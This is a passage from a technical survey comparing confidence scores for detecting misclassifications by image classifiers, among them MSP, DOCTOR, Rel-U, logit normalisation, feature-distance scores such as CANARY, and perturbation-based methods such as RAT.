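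The likely cause is the way the study sampled thresholds. According to an appendix to the DOCTOR paper, the experiments used evenly spaced thresholds between the lowest and highest score instead of trying every possible one, and the results depended heavily on how many were used. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the MSP was 75.7% with ten thresholds, 88.0% with 100 and 93.9% with 10,000. For DOCTOR, the corresponding figures were 69.8%, 85.1% and 93.7%. The MSP therefore leads by 0.2 points with 10,000 thresholds, whereas in the main results DOCTOR leads by 0.2 points. A difference of that size on CIFAR-10 is too small to count as evidence for either score.

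Evenly spaced thresholds can produce different AUROCs for two scores that rank predictions identically, because all predictions between two neighbouring thresholds are treated as tied. For example, if a two-class score is (1 − MSP) / MSP, where MSP is the maximum softmax probability, it runs from 0 to 1, and thresholds 0.1 apart tie every prediction with an MSP above about 0.91. If the score is the MSP itself, ten equal intervals between 0.5 and 1 tie only the predictions above 0.95 at the confident end.

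Granese and colleagues tested a second version of DOCTOR based on that ratio. It must rank predictions in the same order as the MSP for any number of classes, yet its reported AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 68.5%, 25 points lower than the MSP's. Cattelan and Silva, who proved the equivalence, also suspected that the thresholds caused the gap. In a more recent experiment, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *X-MAP*, compared DOCTOR with two other probability-based detectors on spam and legitimate text messages. All three performed identically, which is consistent with the algebra.

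### Learning which confusions matter

DOCTOR treats every pair of classes alike. A prediction split 60 to 40 between cat and dog gets the same score as one split between cat and truck, although classifiers confuse cats with dogs far more often. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, developed a score called Rel-U that learns a weight for each pair:

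Rel-U(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

The weight dᵢⱼ sets how much the uncertainty score rises when the network divides its probability between classes i and j. Setting every weight between different classes to 1 gives DOCTOR. If the weight were 1 for cat and dog but 0.1 for cat and truck, a 0.6/0.4 split would have an uncertainty of 0.48 between cat and dog and 0.048 between cat and truck.

An exact formula gives the weights from a set of labelled predictions, so learning them requires no training loop. For each pair of classes, the formula averages the product of the two probabilities over the wrong predictions and, separately, over the correct ones. The weight is proportional to a weighted difference between the two averages, or zero if that difference is negative. On CIFAR-10, the weights were high for cats and dogs, which were also the classes the network most often confused.

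The extra flexibility requires labelled data. Ten classes form 45 pairs and 100 classes form 4,950, but a classifier with 95% accuracy makes only about 50 errors on 1,000 labelled images. Each error, however, gives some information about several pairs. Dadalto and colleagues found that a few hundred to a few thousand labelled examples were enough to be useful, and that more data generally helped, especially with 100 classes.

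Rel-U alone accepted the fewest errors in 11 of 20 combinations of network, dataset and training method, when each score's threshold was set to accept 95% of correct predictions. For a standard ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, it accepted 14.1% of the errors, compared with 14.3% for DOCTOR and 25.8% for the MSP. But Rel-U and DOCTOR both used a tuned temperature and input pre-processing, while the MSP had no tuning. In another test without temperature tuning or pre-processing, DOCTOR accepted 24.3% and Rel-U 26.2%, about the same as the MSP, so most of their apparent advantage seems to come from the tuning.

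Rel-U had a clearer advantage on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On one badly calibrated network, DOCTOR accepted 76.0% of the network's errors and Rel-U accepted 51.7%. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, lowered DOCTOR's rate to 55.4%, so it achieved most of the improvement that Rel-U got from its learned weights.

### Temperature as a way to change the ranking

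Dividing every logit by a temperature hardly changed the ranking in Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 tests. It can change the ranking more in a network whose probabilities are distorted.

Temperature changes how the MSP ranks the two tied predictions. At T = 0.5, the MSP rises to 0.69 for the prediction with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and to 0.82 for the one with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. At T = 2, they fall to 0.55 and 0.46, so the order reverses. A low temperature makes the MSP behave more like the logit margin because the largest two logits dominate, while a high temperature gives the unlikely classes more influence. Temperature doesn't change how the logit margin or the maximum logit ranks predictions, since it divides all of their values by the same number.

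The usual procedure picks the temperature that makes the probabilities fit held-out labels best. Cattelan and Silva instead picked the one with the lowest AURC. The difference was large on EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate image classifier with an unusually poor MSP. The MSP had a relative AURC of 0.44, where 0 would be perfect. The usual temperature lowered this to 0.35, and theirs lowered it to 0.20.

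### Logit normalisation

Cattelan and Silva got a still better result without using the softmax. Their method, logit normalisation, has three steps:

1. Subtract the average logit from every logit.
2. Divide the results by their p-norm. To compute this norm, raise the absolute values to the power p, add them up and take the p-th root. The operator chooses p on labelled data.
3. Use the largest resulting value as the confidence score.

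With p = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0 and −1 after the first step. Their norm is 1.41, so the score is 0.71. Doubling all the logits leaves the score at 0.71, because the norm doubles as well. The score depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between the logits. It is 0.82 for 3, 0 and 0, where one class has the highest logit, and 0.41 for 3, 3 and 0, where two classes tie for it.

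Cattelan and Silva tried this and many other scores on 84 ImageNet classifiers. The relative AURC for two of them shows how much the answer depends on the network:

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature chosen for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature chosen for ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
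| Maximum logit after normalisation | 0.169 | 0.202 |

No MSP threshold could bring the error rate of EfficientNet-V2-XL below 5%, because too many of its most confident predictions were wrong. After normalisation, the network reached a 2% error rate while accepting 55% of the images. The MSP already worked well for VGG16, an older and less accurate network, and normalisation made the ranking of its predictions by confidence slightly worse.

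Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved noticeably and 26 did not. An operator therefore has to check on labelled data whether normalisation helps, and keep the MSP if it doesn't. On ImageNet, fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose p, which is less than one for every two classes.

The improvement also held when the data changed. When Cattelan and Silva corrupted the images at the second of five severity levels, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 81% to 59%. To regain 81% accuracy on the images it accepted, the system could accept 52% of the corrupted images with the MSP and 59% with normalised logits, even though the score had been tuned only on clean images.

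Cattelan and Silva found that the networks with poor rankings tended to be underconfident, giving too much probability to classes that were not serious candidates. They had expected normalisation to help by correcting overconfidence. Suppose an ImageNet classifier gives its prediction a probability of 0.6. The other 0.4 might belong to one rival class, or it might be spread in tiny amounts over the other 999. The MSP is 0.6 in both cases, but if training has led the network to reserve some probability for every class, the second prediction is probably much less likely to be wrong. The logit margin, a low temperature and logit normalisation all reduce the influence of the unlikely classes, which explains why they tended to help the same networks.

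### Training choices that damage the scores

Label smoothing is one way to train a network not to put all its probability on one class. Ordinary training uses a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Label smoothing takes a small share, α, from the correct class and divides it equally among all classes. With three classes and α = 0.1, the target 1, 0, 0 becomes 0.933, 0.033, 0.033. Label smoothing often makes a classifier slightly more accurate, and it is so common in ImageNet training that some papers don't mention using it.

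Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks that differed only in the smoothing strength α. They tested two kinds of network on ImageNet and a third that labels every pixel in photographs of streets. Smoothing sometimes lowered the error rate when the system accepted every prediction, but it worsened the ranking by confidence in all three, and more smoothing worsened it further. To meet a 1% error target on ImageNet, the smoothed networks could accept almost no images. In one street scene, the ordinary and smoothed networks both mistook part of the pavement for road, but only the smoothed network was highly confident.

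This is odd at first, because smoothing the targets should not change their order. If a network learned the smoothed probabilities perfectly, a more certain prediction would still have a higher MSP. Networks don't fit all inputs equally well, however, and Xia and colleagues traced the damage to the training gradients. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds a downward push on the predicted class's logit of

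α × (true probability that the prediction is right − 1/number of classes)

With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is about 0.095 for a prediction with a 95% chance of being right and about 0.03 for one with a 30% chance. Training therefore holds down confidence more for predictions that are likely to be right than for those that are likely to be wrong. Logit normalisation partly reverses this by lowering the confidence of predictions whose largest logit is high.

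Mixing images can do similar harm. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, so a picture might be 70% cat and 30% dog. In the ResNet-34 tests by Dadalto and colleagues, Mixup raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.4% to 96.1%, but the share of errors that the MSP missed rose from 25.8% to 60.1%. In 10,000 images, it would miss about 234 errors instead of 119. The damage that Li and colleagues found from CutMix fits this pattern, since CutMix also mixes labels.

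Normalising logits during training, rather than afterwards, reduced the same network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.0% to 76.7%, and the share of errors that the MSP accepted rose from 42.9% to 58.3%.

An operator who downloads a pretrained classifier often can't tell which of these methods its developers used. Accuracy is no guide, because developers choose the methods to raise it, so the operator has to measure the ranking directly.

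### Whether anything reliably beats the MSP

The most extensive recent comparison gives little support to the untuned alternatives to the MSP. In October 2026, Shin and Kim tested them on ImageNet classifiers with corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and naturally difficult images. On the three networks for which they give detailed averages, DOCTOR's AUROC was 0.1 to 0.3 points below that of the MSP. The maximum logit was about 5 points below, energy 8 to 16, and GEN, a generalised form of entropy, 3 to 5. Across all five main networks, DOCTOR matched or beat the MSP on excess AURC in only 64 of 385 combinations of network and test set, which does not support the small advantage reported for it in 2021.

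Scores that a network learns during training have not clearly outperformed those computed from its output probabilities. Cattelan and Silva cite a 2023 study by Leo Feng and colleagues, which examined several leading methods that train a classifier to abstain. After training, MSP selected predictions better than each method's own score. Kalita and Singh also use softmax confidence as the baseline for a perturbation-based score.

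The evidence for the tuned repairs is stronger, but only for networks whose MSP is poor before tuning. This may explain why Rabanser and Papernot saw so little effect from temperature. They chose the temperature for calibration and had no reason to expect a poor MSP in all three of their networks.

Shin and Kim compared CANARY, their feature-based detector, with 19 baselines, but these did not include logit normalisation, a temperature chosen for ranking, or Rel-U. CANARY gained most on EfficientNet-B4, the network with the weakest MSP of the three, where AUROC rose from 83.2% to 84.1%. Logit normalisation might have produced some of that gain from the logits alone, and a direct comparison would show how much of it required the features.

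## Scores computed from internal features

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the other output scores leave out some of the information in the network's internal features. For example, a classifier might have only two features, u and v, with logits of u for "cat" and −u for "dog", and v might be close to 0 for every cat in the training data. An image with u = 2 and v = 0 and an image with u = 2 and v = 9 would both have an MSP of 0.98, although the second image's features are unlike those of any training cat. Because the two images have the same logits, a detector must use the features to distinguish them.

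For any one image, the MSP of a real network changes fastest when the features move in one particular direction, and a small step at right angles to that direction leaves it almost unchanged. Shin and Kim therefore describe the MSP of ViT-B/16 as locally blind to 767 of the network's 768 feature dimensions. The information is lost when the logits are reduced to one number, since the 1,000 logits can preserve everything in the 768 features.

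Ignoring 767 directions is less damaging than it sounds, because any smooth score that consists of one number does the same, including the one Shin and Kim propose. Many of those directions may also be unrelated to whether the prediction is right. Shin and Kim accept that the geometry only leaves room for extra information, and that experiments have to show whether any of it helps.

### Distance to the training data

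The best-known feature score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from a centre relative to the usual spread in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute it as follows:

1. Average the features of the training images in each class to get a centre, μ, for that class.
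2. Measure how the features spread around their own class centres, and pool all classes into one covariance matrix, Σ.
3. For a new image with features φ, calculate (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ) for every class. The confidence score is minus the smallest result.

Suppose the centre for cats is at u = 2 and v = 0, and the standard deviation is 1 along u and 0.5 along v, with no correlation. An image at u = 4, v = 0 and another at u = 2, v = 2 are both two units from the centre, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4 for the first and 16 for the second, because cats vary less along v.

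This formula suits features that form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of the same shape around each centre. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested features and found that they were not Gaussian. Their score makes no assumption about the cloud's shape. It scales every feature vector to length 1, stores those of the training images, and measures the distance from a new image to its k-th nearest neighbour among them, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10.

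Both scores are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, the task they were built for. When Lee and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with photographs of house numbers, the MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 89.9%, and the basic Mahalanobis distance with 93.9%. Pre-processing the input and adding distances from earlier layers raised the Mahalanobis result to 99.1%. Across five unfamiliar datasets, Sun and colleagues got an average AUROC of 94.6% with nearest neighbours, 90.9% with the MSP and 86.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), for example, still uses the nearest-neighbour distance.

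### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Shin and Kim tested how well these scores detect misclassifications by ImageNet classifiers under 77 conditions: 75 combinations of image corruption type and strength, a set of naturally difficult photographs, and a set of artistic renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors.

| Score | What it measures | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
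|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | probability of the predicted class | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Mahalanobis | distance to the nearest class centre | 42.3% | 80.7% | 77.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | distance to training images of any class | 49.4% | 52.5% | 68.4% |
| TrustScore | distance to the predicted class compared with its nearest rival | 82.6% | 83.6% | 80.7% |

On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis score was worse than chance, so errors tended to look more familiar than correct predictions. The score can also perform poorly on data that hasn't shifted. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) tested it on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images and measured an AUROC of 46% on one network and 72% on another, compared with 87% and 90% for the MSP.

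A classifier can mislabel a familiar image and label an unusual one correctly. For example, an ambiguous photograph of a cat may have features halfway between those of cats and dogs. These features are close to those of many training images of both animals, so a detector that uses a distance score accepts the photograph whichever label the classifier has chosen. Neither the Mahalanobis nor the nearest-neighbour score compares the predicted class with the closest alternative, the comparison that matters most for an ambiguous image.

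Shin and Kim multiplied the MSP by a measure of how familiar the features are, a rule taken from out-of-distribution research. This lowered the AUROC by 5.6 to 10.6 points on the four networks they tested, because it ranked unusual but correct predictions lower.

TrustScore, from *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018), compares the predicted class with a rival by dividing the input's distance to the nearest other class by its distance to the predicted class. If the nearest dog in the training data is 6 units away and the nearest cat is 3 units away, a "cat" prediction scores 2 and a "dog" prediction scores 0.5. The full method first removes the most isolated training examples in each class so that a few outliers or wrong labels don't distort the distances.

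Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and well-separated classes, a high TrustScore means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low one means it probably disagrees. A high score does not guarantee a correct label, since even the best possible classifier is often wrong on ambiguous inputs.

In their experiments, TrustScore beat the classifier's own confidence on small datasets with few features. Its advantage shrank as they trained a digit classifier to higher accuracy, and it had little or no advantage on larger image datasets. They call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". In the table, TrustScore is far more dependable than the other two distance scores, but the MSP beats it on all three networks.

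Comparison with the predicted class can work better for simpler classifiers. X-MAP, the spam detector from Zhang and colleagues, checks whether the words and other features behind a prediction match the usual profile for that label. Its best version outperformed the probability-based detectors at finding errors among messages that a logistic regression model labelled as spam, with an AUROC of 97.6%, but did worse than they did among messages labelled as legitimate.

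### Networks trained to predict errors

Instead of choosing a distance by hand, one can train a second network to recognise errors from the features. ConfidNet, introduced in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019), learns to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. If the classifier gives 0.67 to cat, 0.24 to dog and 0.09 to fox, this probability is 0.67 if the picture shows a cat and 0.24 if it shows a dog. A true-class probability above 1/2 means the prediction is right, and one below 1/3 (one divided by the number of classes) means it is wrong.

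The true class of a new image is unknown, so ConfidNet estimates the probability that the classifier assigns to it. ConfidNet has five layers that take the classifier's last features as input, and Corbière and colleagues train it on labelled images to minimise the squared difference between its estimate and the true-class probability. They then fine-tune a separate copy of the feature layers for ConfidNet, which leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged but requires running both copies. A follow-up, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), found that adding more layers to ConfidNet made no difference.

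The gains over the MSP were small on the harder datasets. The AUROC rose from 91.5% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-100. TrustScore was below the MSP on both, at 88.5% and 84.2%.

An accurate classifier makes few errors for such a network to learn from. When a prediction is right, the true-class probability equals the MSP, so ConfidNet can learn where the MSP is too high only from errors. The graded target still helps, because ConfidNet can at least learn to reproduce the MSP from correct predictions. When Corbière and colleagues replaced this target with a plain "right" or "wrong", their main measure on CIFAR-10, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, fell from 49.9% to 48.0%. This measure is higher when more of the flagged predictions are real errors.

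Training the detector on held-out images exposes it to a higher rate of errors, since a classifier makes more mistakes on images it has not seen, but a held-out set is small. Corbière and colleagues set aside 10% of the data, which for handwritten digits is about 6,000 images. At over 97% accuracy, these contain fewer than 180 errors. For a simple digit classifier, training on held-out images lowered the same measure from 57.3% to 33.4%.

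On CIFAR-100, the classifier was 95.6% accurate on its 45,000 training images but only 66.0% accurate on the 5,000 held-out images. The held-out images still produced about 1,700 errors, nearly as many as the roughly 2,000 from the training images, so learned error predictors have the most errors to train on when the classifier is inaccurate. On this dataset, training the error predictor on the held-out images worked slightly better than training it on the classifier's training images (73.9% against 73.7%).

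Another option is to manufacture errors. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) used a digit classifier with 99.65% accuracy. It made only 35 errors on 10,000 images, so they pasted black squares onto images until it got enough of them wrong to train a detector. Their detector, Introspection-Net, is a three-layer network that reads the logits rather than the features before them. They trained it on normal images, the manufactured errors, random noise, pictures from other datasets and adversarial examples.

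On CIFAR-10 errors deliberately caused with black squares, Introspection-Net had an AUROC of 69.8%, against 67.6% for the MSP and 65.8% for TrustScore. These errors may not resemble the ones a classifier makes in use. Introspection-Net did far better on noise and on some adversarial examples, but it had been trained on the same kinds of input, so those results are weak evidence of how well it would detect a new attack.

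### What the features add to the MSP

CANARY, Shin and Kim's detector, adds one feature score to the MSP. To choose that score, they varied which part of the features to use, how to measure distance, and whether to compare an image with all training images or only with those in its predicted class.

When Shin and Kim used the feature score alone, the choice of comparison group had the largest effect on the AUROC. Using only the predicted class changed it by 5.6 points, compared with 2.1 for the choice of which part of the features to use and 1.5 for the type of distance. When they combined the score with the MSP, the 5.6-point difference shrank to about 0.2. They attribute this to training, which concentrates the differences between classes in the directions the final layer uses, so the MSP already contains most of what a class-based distance measures. A strong detector can therefore add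 almost nothing to the MSP, and a weaker one can add more if it makes different mistakes.

On naturally difficult photographs, comparing an image with the predicted class still improved on the MSP for every network, while comparing it with all training images made detection worse for ViT-B/16.

CANARY needs no further training of the classifier. It uses the features of training images that the classifier labels correctly, and scores a new image in four steps:

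1. **Residual projection.** Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the stored features vary most. CANARY removes the top 512 and keeps the rest, called the residual. On ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 dimensions.
2. **Per-class neighbour distance.** CANARY measures the distance from the new image's residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class.
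3. **Percentile calibration.** It compares this distance with those of correctly classified validation images. If the distance is larger than 90% of theirs, the residual score is 0.1. CANARY converts the MSP to the same scale, so that a low value again means an unusually doubtful prediction.
4. **Weighted fusion.** The final score is w × ln(MSP score) + (1 − w) × ln(residual score). The operator chooses the weight w on labelled validation images.

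For example, two predictions might both have an MSP score of 0.5, but the first has a typical residual score of 0.6 and the second has 0.01. With w = 0.8, their final scores are −0.66 and −1.48. The second ranks the same as a prediction with a typical residual score and an MSP score of only 0.18. With w = 0.95, the equivalent MSP score is 0.40, so the residual score has much less influence.

Nearest neighbours suit this purpose because the distribution of the residuals depends on the network. The residuals were close to Gaussian on ViT-B/16 but had many more extreme values on the other four main networks. No single formula fitted all five, but the neighbour distance was the best choice or close to it on each.

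The projection seems to matter much less than Shin and Kim suggest. They argue that a feature score has to remove the main directions to avoid repeating the MSP. But when they varied the number of removed directions, starting from none, CANARY's AUROC changed by at most 0.21 points on any of the five networks. On Swin-B, where CANARY gains 0.8 points over the MSP, the AUROC changed by less than 0.1 points. Most of the gain must therefore come from the per-class distance and the weighting. The projection's clearest benefit is that it reduces the storage for each training image on ViT-B/16 from 768 numbers to 256.

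### How much CANARY gains

CANARY's record against the MSP, 382 of 385 conditions matched or improved by excess AURC, covers the same 77 conditions on each of five networks. By AUROC the count was 379. CANARY was also the best of all 20 detectors in 308 conditions by excess AURC. The average gains were small:

| Network | MSP on normal images (AUROC) | Weight on the MSP | MSP under shift (AUROC) | CANARY under shift (AUROC) | Gain in points |
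|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8% | 0.95 | 85.4% | 85.5% | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.6% | 0.95 | 83.9% | 84.0% | 0.12 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.1% | 0.80 | 85.3% | 85.8% | 0.45 |
| Swin-B | 86.1% | 0.80 | 83.0% | 83.8% | 0.79 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 84.8% | 0.70 | 83.2% | 84.1% | 0.88 |

A gain of 0.08 points means that, out of 10,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, CANARY puts about eight more in the right order. On EfficientNet-B4, it puts 88 more pairs in the right order. The largest gain for that network was on artistic renditions, where the AUROC rose from 81.3% to 84.1%.

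The weaker the MSP is on normal images, the more CANARY helps. Shin and Kim call this the headroom law, and it lets an operator estimate the benefit before deployment. To check whether the type of network explained the pattern, they compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The version with the weaker MSP gained 0.42 points from CANARY, and the other gained 0.08. This check used only one pair of networks, and the law itself is an unproven pattern observed across nine ImageNet networks.

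CANARY rarely does worse than the MSP, but how often it does depends on how strong the MSP already is. On the larger ViT-L/16, CANARY did worse in 11 of 77 conditions, never by more than 0.05 points. On CIFAR-100, it did worse in 14 of 150 conditions, again by tiny amounts.

Other detectors sometimes outperform CANARY. fDBD, which uses the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, beat it on artistic renditions with all five networks. With ViT-B/16, fDBD's AUROC on these images was 85.6%, against 82.9% for CANARY. But fDBD matched or beat the MSP in only 53 of the 385 conditions, so CANARY is the safer choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect.

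The extra computation takes about 50 microseconds for a single image on a consumer graphics card, and storing the ImageNet residuals for ViT-B/16 takes about 0.6 GB. But the operator needs the network's features and its training images, which a company that buys access only to a classifier's outputs will not have.

CANARY cannot detect an error whose features are typical of the wrong class, because both of its scores will then be high. An attacker might create such errors, since an attack can target features as well as outputs. Shin and Kim did not test adversarial inputs and left them to future work.

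### Combining several layers

Earlier layers may show that the network reached its answer in an unusual way. MACS, Capelli and colleagues' method, examines how the network processes an image at 13 layers of the convolutional network VGG16 or 25 layers of ViT-B/16. At each layer, it compresses the activations (the numbers the layer works with) and assigns them to clusters found in the training data. The labels of the training images in those clusters give a rough probability for each class. For a typical photograph of a truck, these probabilities might favour vehicles in general in the early layers and trucks only near the last layer.

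MACS puts the probabilities from all the layers into one table. Its score is the cosine similarity between this table and the average table for training images that the network correctly and confidently assigned to the predicted class. The score is close to 1 when the two tables have similar patterns. Unlike the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, MACS needs no examples of unfamiliar or adversarial inputs.

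On ordinary CIFAR-100 errors, MACS ranked predictions worse than the MSP, although Capelli and colleagues present it as better than earlier methods. Its AUROC was 83% on VGG16 and 87% on ViT-B/16, compared with 87% and 90% for the MSP. MACS did slightly better when each detector's threshold was set to accept 95% of the correct predictions. It then let through 63% of the errors on VGG16 and 55% on ViT-B/16, compared with 65% and 57% for the MSP. Running the classifier with MACS took 3.8 times as long as running it alone on VGG16, and almost twice as long on ViT-B/16.

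Training a detector to combine the layers did not help with ordinary errors either. Capelli and colleagues fitted the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector to the classifier's mistakes on its training images. On new images, its AUROC was 61% for VGG16 and 56% for ViT-B/16.

The additional layers helped more against attacks that produce confident errors. For images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), MACS had an AUROC of 79% on VGG16 and 87% on ViT-B/16, while the MSP was near chance at 50% and 55%. However, these attacks were designed to fool only the classifier, not to evade MACS.

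## Scores that test whether a prediction survives small changes

The scores described so far use a single version of the image. Others are computed by altering the image slightly, running the classifier again and checking whether the prediction changes. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when mirrored or slightly brightened. If the classifier labels the original "cat" and the mirrored copy "dog", at least one label must be wrong, so a prediction that changes this easily is doubtful.

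A classifier can give every altered copy of an input the same wrong label, so a stable prediction is not necessarily correct. Each copy also requires another forward pass, which is worthwhile only if the score detects errors that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) misses.

### Comparing and averaging altered copies

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, tested the simplest version on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They mirrored each image and measured how much the classifier's probabilities changed. Ranking predictions by this change gave an AUROC of 80.9%, hardly better than the MSP's 80.7%. Blurring the image or changing its contrast did slightly worse than the MSP, and removing the colour did much worse, at 70.8%.

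They then trained a small network to predict errors from the logits of the original and five altered copies, which raised the AUROC to 84.6%. A similar network that used only the original's logits reached 81.3%, so most of the gain came from the copies. On ImageNet the copies added less, raising the AUROC from 86.6% to 87.5%.

Averaging over copies, known as test-time augmentation, needs no trained detector. In *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020) kept the class predicted for the original image and used its average probability over the original and the copies as the confidence score. If "cat" gets 0.67 on the original and 0.80 and 0.30 on two copies, the score is 0.59. They measured performance by the area under the risk-coverage curve, rescaled so that the worst possible ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. Averaging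 raised this measure from 93.0 to 94.1 on CIFAR-10, from 86.8 to 88.1 on CIFAR-100, and from 69.0 to 83.9 on photographs of house numbers. With a 1% error target, averaging let the system accept 56% of the house numbers instead of 17%.

These results required between 13 and 40 altered copies of each image, and the alterations have to suit the data. Mirroring doesn't change what a photo of a horse shows, for example, but it turns most digits into shapes that are no longer digits. On the house numbers, the MSP of the mirrored copy alone scored 38.6, compared with 68.1 for the original. Bahat and Shakhnarovich therefore used some labelled images from each dataset to choose the alterations for that dataset.

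Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image can greatly reduce accuracy if the alterations are unsuitable. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) tested this averaging with four kinds of classifier on three sets of medical images, and accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations. With 50 copies, the accuracy of one network on tissue slides dropped from 87.0% to 55.4%. Replacing the original with a single altered copy had lowered that network's accuracy by 43 points, and adding more copies recovered only part of the loss. The alterations must have misled the network systematically, because random errors would have averaged out. The images were only 28 pixels wide, so even a slight rotation changes many of the pixel values.

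Medeiros measured accuracy and calibration, not error detection. An operator can avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the label predicted for the original input and averaging only the confidence over the altered copies. But if the copies are misleading enough to reduce accuracy, the averaged confidence is unlikely to be a good guide to errors either.

### The smallest change that flips the class

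The robust radius is the size of the smallest change to the image that makes the classifier switch to another class. Yan and Weng (2025) proposed it in *RAT* as a confidence score for detecting misclassifications. They measure the size of a change by the largest shift in any pixel value, the same measure used for the perturbation budget.

The radius and the logit margin can depend on different rival classes. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Each step moves every pixel value by 0.001 in the most harmful direction, which lowers the cat logit by 0.3 and raises the dog logit by 0.2 and the fox logit by 0.8. The gap between cat and dog is 1 and shrinks by 0.5 per step, so it closes after 2 steps. The gap between cat and fox is 2 but shrinks by 1.1 per step, so it closes after about 1.8 steps. The nearest rival is therefore fox, at a radius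 of about 0.0018, although dog has the second-highest logit.

Computing the exact radius is impractical for a large network, so Yan and Weng developed two estimates. The slower one moves all the pixel values in the direction given by the gradient, doubles the distance until the class changes, and then locates the crossing point more precisely by repeated halving. The faster one, RR-Fast, assumes the logits change linearly, as in the example. Both need one gradient computation, but the slower one needs 25 forward passes and RR-Fast needs two.

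On CIFAR-10, RR-Fast processed 825 images per second with an AUROC of 95.7%. The slower estimate processed 60 per second with an AUROC of 95.9%, and FAB, an established method, processed 18 per second with an AUROC of 96.3%. A rough estimate of the radius is therefore enough. The MSP ran at 952 images per second, but that figure probably includes the gradient-based pre-processing that the study used for its baselines. Without it, the MSP would be much faster.

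### Training a network to separate the radii

Radius Aware Training (RAT) changes the classifier so that the radius better indicates whether a prediction is correct. It builds on adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to increase its error. Yan and Weng found that ordinary adversarial training moved both correct and wrong predictions away from the boundary. The median radius became almost four times as large for correct predictions and three times as large for wrong ones, but the AUROC of the radius fell slightly, from 82.9% to 82.5%.

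RAT adds a small change to each training image. If the network classifies the image correctly, the change makes it harder to classify, which pushes the decision boundary away from the image. If the network misclassifies the image, the change makes it easier, so training does less to correct mistakes that are already close to the boundary. The table gives the AUROC for detecting misclassifications.

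| Dataset and network | MSP, standard training | MSP, RAT | Robust radius, RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 89.8% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 92.4% | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 86.7% | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 84.6% | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 86.4% | 86.8% | 84.7% |

In the first row, the share of correct predictions rejected to catch 95% of the errors fell from 58.7% to 13.7%. But the radius lost its advantage on the harder datasets, and on ImageNet it was worse than the plain MSP of the original network. The training is the more dependable part of the method, because it helped the MSP in every row.

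RAT's special treatment of wrong predictions may matter less than its name suggests. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28, the AUROC of the radius was 92.6% with standard training, 95.5% with ordinary adversarial training and 95.9% with RAT. Most of the improvement came from ordinary adversarial training, and the 0.4 points that RAT added are within the variation between runs.

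RAT also did better than the other methods on all 15 types of corruption that Yan and Weng applied to CIFAR-10 images. Among predictions with a high MSP, every score was worse at detecting errors, but the radius's performance fell least.

### The Decision Consistency Framework

In October 2026, Kalita and Singh tested whether checks of this kind add anything to the confidence the classifier already reports. Their Decision Consistency Framework makes six altered copies of each image. It rotates the image by two degrees, brightens it, adds faint noise, raises the contrast, blurs it slightly and compresses it as a JPEG, each in a separate copy. The consistency score is

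C = ½ S + ½ (1 − D)

where S, the label stability, is the share of copies that keep the original label, and D is the average change in the MSP, ignoring its direction. Suppose five of six copies of the cat image keep the label "cat" and the MSP moves by 0.05 on average. Then S is 0.83 and the consistency score is 0.89.

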